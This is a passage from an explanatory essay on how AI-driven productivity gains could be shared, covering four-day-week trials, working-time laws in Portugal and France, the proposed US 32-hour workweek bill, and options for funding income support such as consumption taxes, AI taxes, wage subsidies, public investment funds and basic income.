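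Output per hour can also rise by 25% without anyone working faster. If ten people work 40 hours each and agents take over a fifth of the work, the company needs 320 hours from people instead of 400. It can give all ten a 32-hour week or lay off two of them, and output per hour rises by the same amount either way. If each person is paid $800 a week, payroll stays at $8,000 with the shorter week and falls to $6,400 with the layoffs.

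An employee who uses AI to work faster has some bargaining power, because the employer loses part of the gain if that employee leaves. When an agent does the task alone, the employer keeps the gain even if employees leave.

### Four-day-week trials

Some companies already offer a shorter week at full pay. The campaign group 4 Day Week Global (2025) promotes a model it calls 100:80:100, in which workers receive 100% of their pay for 80% of their hours and maintain 100% of their output. This requires output per hour to rise by 25%.

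The largest study of the four-day week so far, led by the sociologist Wen Fan and published in July 2025, followed 2,896 people at 141 companies in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Each company first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Six months after the change, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health than they had shortly before it. Their well-being was still high 12 months after the start. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) attributes much of the improvement to better sleep and to employees feeling more able to do their work.

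The companies volunteered, and managers who expected a four-day week to fail were unlikely to sign up. Employees rated themselves, knowing that good results might help them keep the extra day off. New Atlas notes that the companies in the comparison group were all in the US and that nonprofits and social services were overrepresented, so differences between the groups may have many causes besides the shorter week.

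People plausibly feel better with an extra day off, even if the trial exaggerates how much. The evidence on output is weaker, because Fan's team did not analyze companywide productivity. More than 90% of the companies kept the four-day week, so output presumably didn't collapse. In a comment for the think tank CEPR on an earlier experiment, the economist Dean Baker (2022) explained why the definition of productivity matters. If "productivity did not fall" means that output per hour stayed the same, a four-day week produces 20% less, and few employers could afford to keep paying five days' wages.

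The trial also didn't test AI. Companies found much of the time by reorganizing work, such as by cutting meetings. A company that has already done this would need another way to save time, and AI could be one.

### When the law shortens the week

A law applies to reluctant companies too, so its effects are better evidence of what a general 32-hour week would do. In 1996 Portugal cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps and barred employers from cutting monthly salaries to match. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compared firms that had to shorten at least one employee's week with firms where nobody worked more than 40 hours.

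Average hours at the affected firms fell by about 2.5 a week, or 6%, and hourly pay rose by about the same percentage. The firms employed about 2% fewer people, mainly because they hired less, although keeping total hours the same would have required roughly 6% more. Sales fell by 4%, but sales per hour rose by 4.4%, which offset much but not all of the increase in hourly pay.

Other Portuguese firms had shortened the week earlier through collective agreements. Hourly pay rose there too, but productivity rose with it, and neither sales nor employment fell. Firms that could shorten the week cheaply were probably more willing to agree to it, so bargaining itself may not be why they avoided losses. Still, the contrast is a good argument for letting unions and employers decide which workplaces change first.

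Raposo and van Ours viewed the same law more favorably in two papers. *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Earnings* (2008) found that affected workers kept about the same monthly earnings and were no more likely to lose their jobs. Employment could still have fallen, because a study of people who already have jobs misses those whom a firm never hires. *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010) found that the law increased employment because fewer jobs disappeared, which is harder to reconcile with a fall in employment. Asai and colleagues excluded firms that earlier bargaining had probably influenced, and this may explain some of the difference.

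France cut its standard week to 35 hours around 2000. One study found that firms that switched early gained jobs relative to others, but the government had also reduced employers' social security contributions, which makes it cheaper to employ people. Other research on France found no increase in employment. Jennifer Hunt also found no increase when she studied the shorter weeks that German unions had negotiated since the mid-1980s. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) covers national reforms across Europe from 1995 to 2007, and Asai and colleagues list it among the studies that found no positive effect on employment.

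The effect on well-being was better. The economist Anthony Lepinteur found that workers affected by the Portuguese and French laws became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure time. Unlike the employers in the four-day-week trial, theirs had not volunteered, so his finding supports the trial's results and helps address that weakness.

Cutting the week from 40 to 32 hours at full pay would raise hourly pay by 25%, a much bigger change than Portugal's. In Portugal, employment fell by about a third of a percent for each 1% increase in hourly pay. At that ratio, a 32-hour week would eliminate about 8% of jobs. This is a rough guide because firms may respond differently to such a large change and AI could cover more of the cost. But it suggests that productivity gains should come before the shorter week, or at least at the same time.

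### Proposals for a 32-hour week

On September 8, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced that they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first proposed in 2021. In a statement from his office, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, Sanders argues that the gains from AI and robotics should benefit working families, "not just a handful of billionaires and corporate CEOs." The statement lists the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, and the unions of auto, service, and food and commercial workers among the bill's supporters.

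The 2024 text of the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* would lower the overtime threshold to 38 hours a week in the first year, then to 36, 34 and finally 32. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. They "may not reduce the total workweek compensation rate" or benefits because of the change.

For the employee on $20 an hour, a great deal depends on that last rule.

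| Rule | Pay for 32 hours | Pay for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | $640 | $800 |
| Overtime after 32 hours, old hourly rate | $640 | $880 |
| Overtime after 32 hours, weekly pay of $800 protected | $800 | $1,100 |

In the last row, the regular rate rises to $25, so each of the eight overtime hours costs $37.50. An employer could avoid the premium and bring the total down to $1,000 by paying someone else $25 an hour for those eight hours. It could also give the work to an AI agent, so the law might shorten the week without creating any jobs. The ban on pay cuts seems to do little for new hires, who have no previous pay to cut.

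The bill covers only employees with overtime rights, according to Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). Salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime rules would gain nothing from it, even if they supervise agents in the evening. In Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders' 32-hour workweek plan could make life 'more unaffordable'*, David McIntosh, who heads the conservative group Club for Growth, argues that workers could lose jobs and benefits under the bill. The Portuguese evidence offers some support for his warning about jobs.

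State legislators have proposed similar changes. A Washington State bill would require overtime pay after 32 hours, and its summary on BillTrack50 mentions automation and AI. Opponents said that hourly workers would take home less unless their wages rose, according to Allwork.Space's *Washington Considers 32-Hour Workweek, Shifting Overtime Rules* (2026). That could happen because an employer can avoid overtime by sending people home after 32 hours with $640, as the table's middle row shows. A Rhode Island bill would have required employers with at least 500 employees to pay 40 hours' wages for 32 hours of work. A committee set it aside for further study in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Labor and Labor Relations* (2026).

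A more cautious version, in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, is for employers and unions to run temporary trials of a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay and make the change permanent if productivity holds up, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Running a trial first reduces the risk of job losses, but it leaves the decision with employers, who stand to lose $300 a week in the example above. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory".

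Anthropic's economic framework of June 2026 focuses on income rather than hours. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the framework, recommends different measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. The measures begin with training grants and incentives to keep staff, and may end with a basic income. US unemployment was 4.3% when the framework came out (Fortune, 2026).

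Unemployment may be a poor trigger. Total employment has grown even as employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other young people. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labor's share of income, because people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

Workers could take the extra time off as leave instead of a shorter week. Eight hours a week is 416 hours a year, or more than ten weeks of leave. Estlund (2019), in *Three Big Ideas for a Future of Less Work*, would expand paid leave, holidays and voluntary part-time work before shortening everyone's week, because people differ in how much they want to work and when. A parent may prefer ten weeks off in the summer to having every Friday off. Leave would also suit workplaces that need the same number of people every day.

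### When benefits depend on payroll

Shorter hours help people who have jobs, but those who lose their jobs need income from another source. Much of the money for that income now comes from wages.

US employers and employees each pay 7.65% of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare. If the company in the earlier example has ten employees earning $800 a week, it and they pay a total of $1,224 a week. If it lays off two of them, the total falls to $979, though the company produces as much as before. The two may need unemployment benefits and may lose their health insurance. If the company instead gives all ten a 32-hour week at full pay, the total remains $1,224. A 32-hour week at the old hourly rate would reduce it to $979, the same as the layoffs.

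The company may pay more tax on its profits after the layoffs, but only if competition doesn't force it to pass the savings on to customers. Any extra tax revenue also doesn't automatically go to the programs that lost payroll tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, points out that most rich countries tax labor income considerably more heavily than capital income. Output can therefore grow faster than government revenue.

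Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that as labor's share of income approaches zero, so does the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of output. In the earlier example, the economy grows from $100 to $1,000 while wages rise only from $60 to $66. A 30% tax on wages then raises $19.80, up from $18. That revenue still pays for the old benefits, but it falls from 18% of output to about 2%, so people who live on those benefits get almost none of the growth.

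AI has not yet eroded the labor tax base. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warns against assuming that AI will quickly destroy it, and payroll data so far support that caution. But governments are slow to change tax systems, so it makes sense to plan for the loss before it happens.

### Who would pay, and who would qualify?

| Method | Who pays | What is hard to measure | Does it depend on jobs? |
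|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Workers, consumers and owners, depending on the tax | Undeclared income and sales | Revenue from income tax does, to a large extent |
| Taxes on profits | Mainly owners | Which profits go beyond a normal return, and where a company earned them | No |
| Taxes on automation or AI use | AI users or suppliers | How much human work the AI replaced | No |
| Wage subsidies | Taxpayers | How much employers keep by paying less | Yes, only people with jobs benefit |
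| Public investment funds | Whoever supplies the first money | The value of AI companies without traded shares | No |
| Basic income | Whoever pays the taxes behind it | Very little | No |

**General taxation.** Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labor. Owners of capital pay these taxes when they spend, even if they earn no wages. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, $125 buys $100 of goods under a 25% consumption tax, and a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth would leave the same $100 to spend.

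The drawback is that a retired cleaner's savings lose a fifth of their value, just as a billionaire's do. But if the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts, people who spend little receive more than they pay, so they can still benefit overall.

**Taxes on profits.** Economists separate the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, from anything above that. Suppose investors would build a data center for an 8% return and it earns 20%. They would still have built it if they had expected to pay tax on the other 12 points. A tax on the first 8 would stop some data centers from being built, leaving less output to share. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor high taxes on the excess, but acknowledge that it is hard to identify. For example, a 20% return may compensate an investor for taking a risk on which nine others lost their money.

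OpenAI's paper mentions higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns," according to *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026). An official would struggle to say which part of a bank's profits is AI-driven.

**Taxes on automation or AI use.** The paper also suggests "taxes related to automated labor" without defining them. The government could tax robots, computing power, or the tokens that AI models read and write. Tokens are easy to count but are a poor measure of how much human work an agent replaced, since the tax would fall by half if a model did the same job with half the tokens.

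At the help desk, employees' wages of $2,520 a week produce about $386 in payroll taxes, including the employees' half. A tax on the $500 agent would have to be 77% of its price to raise as much. The agent would then cost $886, still about a third of what the staff cost. So in a case like this, a tax on agents could replace the lost revenue without saving any jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood would not tax this agent for now. They would tax AI services that households buy but exempt those that businesses use in production, because taxing a production method pushes firms toward more expensive methods. ITIF opposes any tax on AI use, arguing that it would raise the cost of technology that a country needs to compete.

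Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, however, have argued that when it is costly to redistribute income afterward, a tax on technology that replaces labor can be worth its inefficiency. The tax encourages developers to build tools that make workers more productive. But they expect it to stop working once AI has severely reduced the value of labor. The case for such a tax is therefore strongest early on, while developers can still choose between helping workers and replacing them.

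Korinek and Lockwood also give different advice for a more distant scenario, where autonomous AI systems own most capital and reinvest it for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss that wealth, so governments would have to tax the capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best annual tax rate is about 4%, the rate at which people are commonly assumed to discount the future.

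**Wage subsidies** let people accept a low wage and still have a decent income. The public pays for them, so they give employers no extra reason to automate, but they cost more as agents improve. If competition from an agent limits someone's pay to $4 an hour, raising their income to $15 an hour takes a subsidy of $11. If the agent's price halves, the subsidy has to rise to $13. Employers may also offer lower wages, knowing the government will make up the difference. A minimum wage would then serve the additional purpose of limiting how far they can cut pay.

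Paying someone $13 an hour for work that software would do for $2 is odd unless the job has some value besides its output. Korinek and Megan Juelfs suggest that governments should make support conditional on work only if people underestimate how work benefits them or others. Estlund thinks work does have value besides its output, because cooperation between colleagues creates ties that hold a society together. Unemployment also hurts people in ways that lost income doesn't explain.

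Anthropic proposes a narrower measure, wage insurance, which typically pays part of the difference in pay when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. If an employee goes from $1,000 a week to $700, insurance that covers half the loss adds $150 a week. It rewards people for returning to work, but pays nothing until they find a job.

OpenAI proposes a public fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Its paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to finance the fund, The Decoder reports. Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds as insurance, because the returns would stay modest if AI disappoints and rise if it transforms the economy, which is when wages are most at risk.

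A fund that pays everyone would have to be very large. At a 4% payout, paying each person $1,000 a year requires $25,000 of investments per person, or about $8.5 trillion for the US population. A fund that buys shares before they rise in value needs less money, which is a good argument for starting early. Anthropic suggests opening existing tax-favored investment accounts to more people and letting those accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies.

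A **basic income** is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 265 million US adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, a little under half of what the federal government spent in 2025. Taxes would recover some of this from people who don't need it, and the payment could replace some existing benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*. He presents a basic income as a response to a permanent fall in the demand for labor.

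### Should protection depend on having a job?

Some supporters of workers' rights want to keep income and benefits tied to employment. Employees can strike or quit if an employer breaks a promise, but people who receive a basic income have no work to withhold. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor faced a budget deficit and cut the dividend roughly in half. A national payment that depended on taxing a few AI companies could be vulnerable in the same way, especially if those companies had a lot of political influence.

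People who would separate benefits from employment reply that this bargaining power depends on the employer needing the employee. A strike at the help desk would achieve little if the company could switch to a $500 agent the next day. Estlund's *Automation and Work* describes standard employment as a "fortress" that a growing number of people cannot enter. If only people with standard jobs get health insurance and a decent income, those who most need help get none. One proposal in OpenAI's paper is that companies that save money with AI should spend more on pensions, healthcare and childcare, but employees whom an agent has already replaced would not receive these benefits.

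Public programs aren't always easy to cut, either. Social Security has lasted for decades although retired people can't strike, largely because they vote and feel that they paid for their pensions. Protections for employees can also weaken without being repealed. The federal minimum wage, for example, has lost value since 2009 as prices rose. Whether a benefit lasts seems to depend on whether the people who rely on it are numerous and organized enough to defend it. A payment to everyone has more potential defenders than one for the unemployed.

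The disagreement is mostly about income and insurance, since limits on hours have to apply to employers either way. A basic income could make those limits easier to enforce, because employees who can afford to quit can more easily refuse a 60-hour week. But it would not replace the limits, since most people can't live on $1,000 a month and would still need their jobs.
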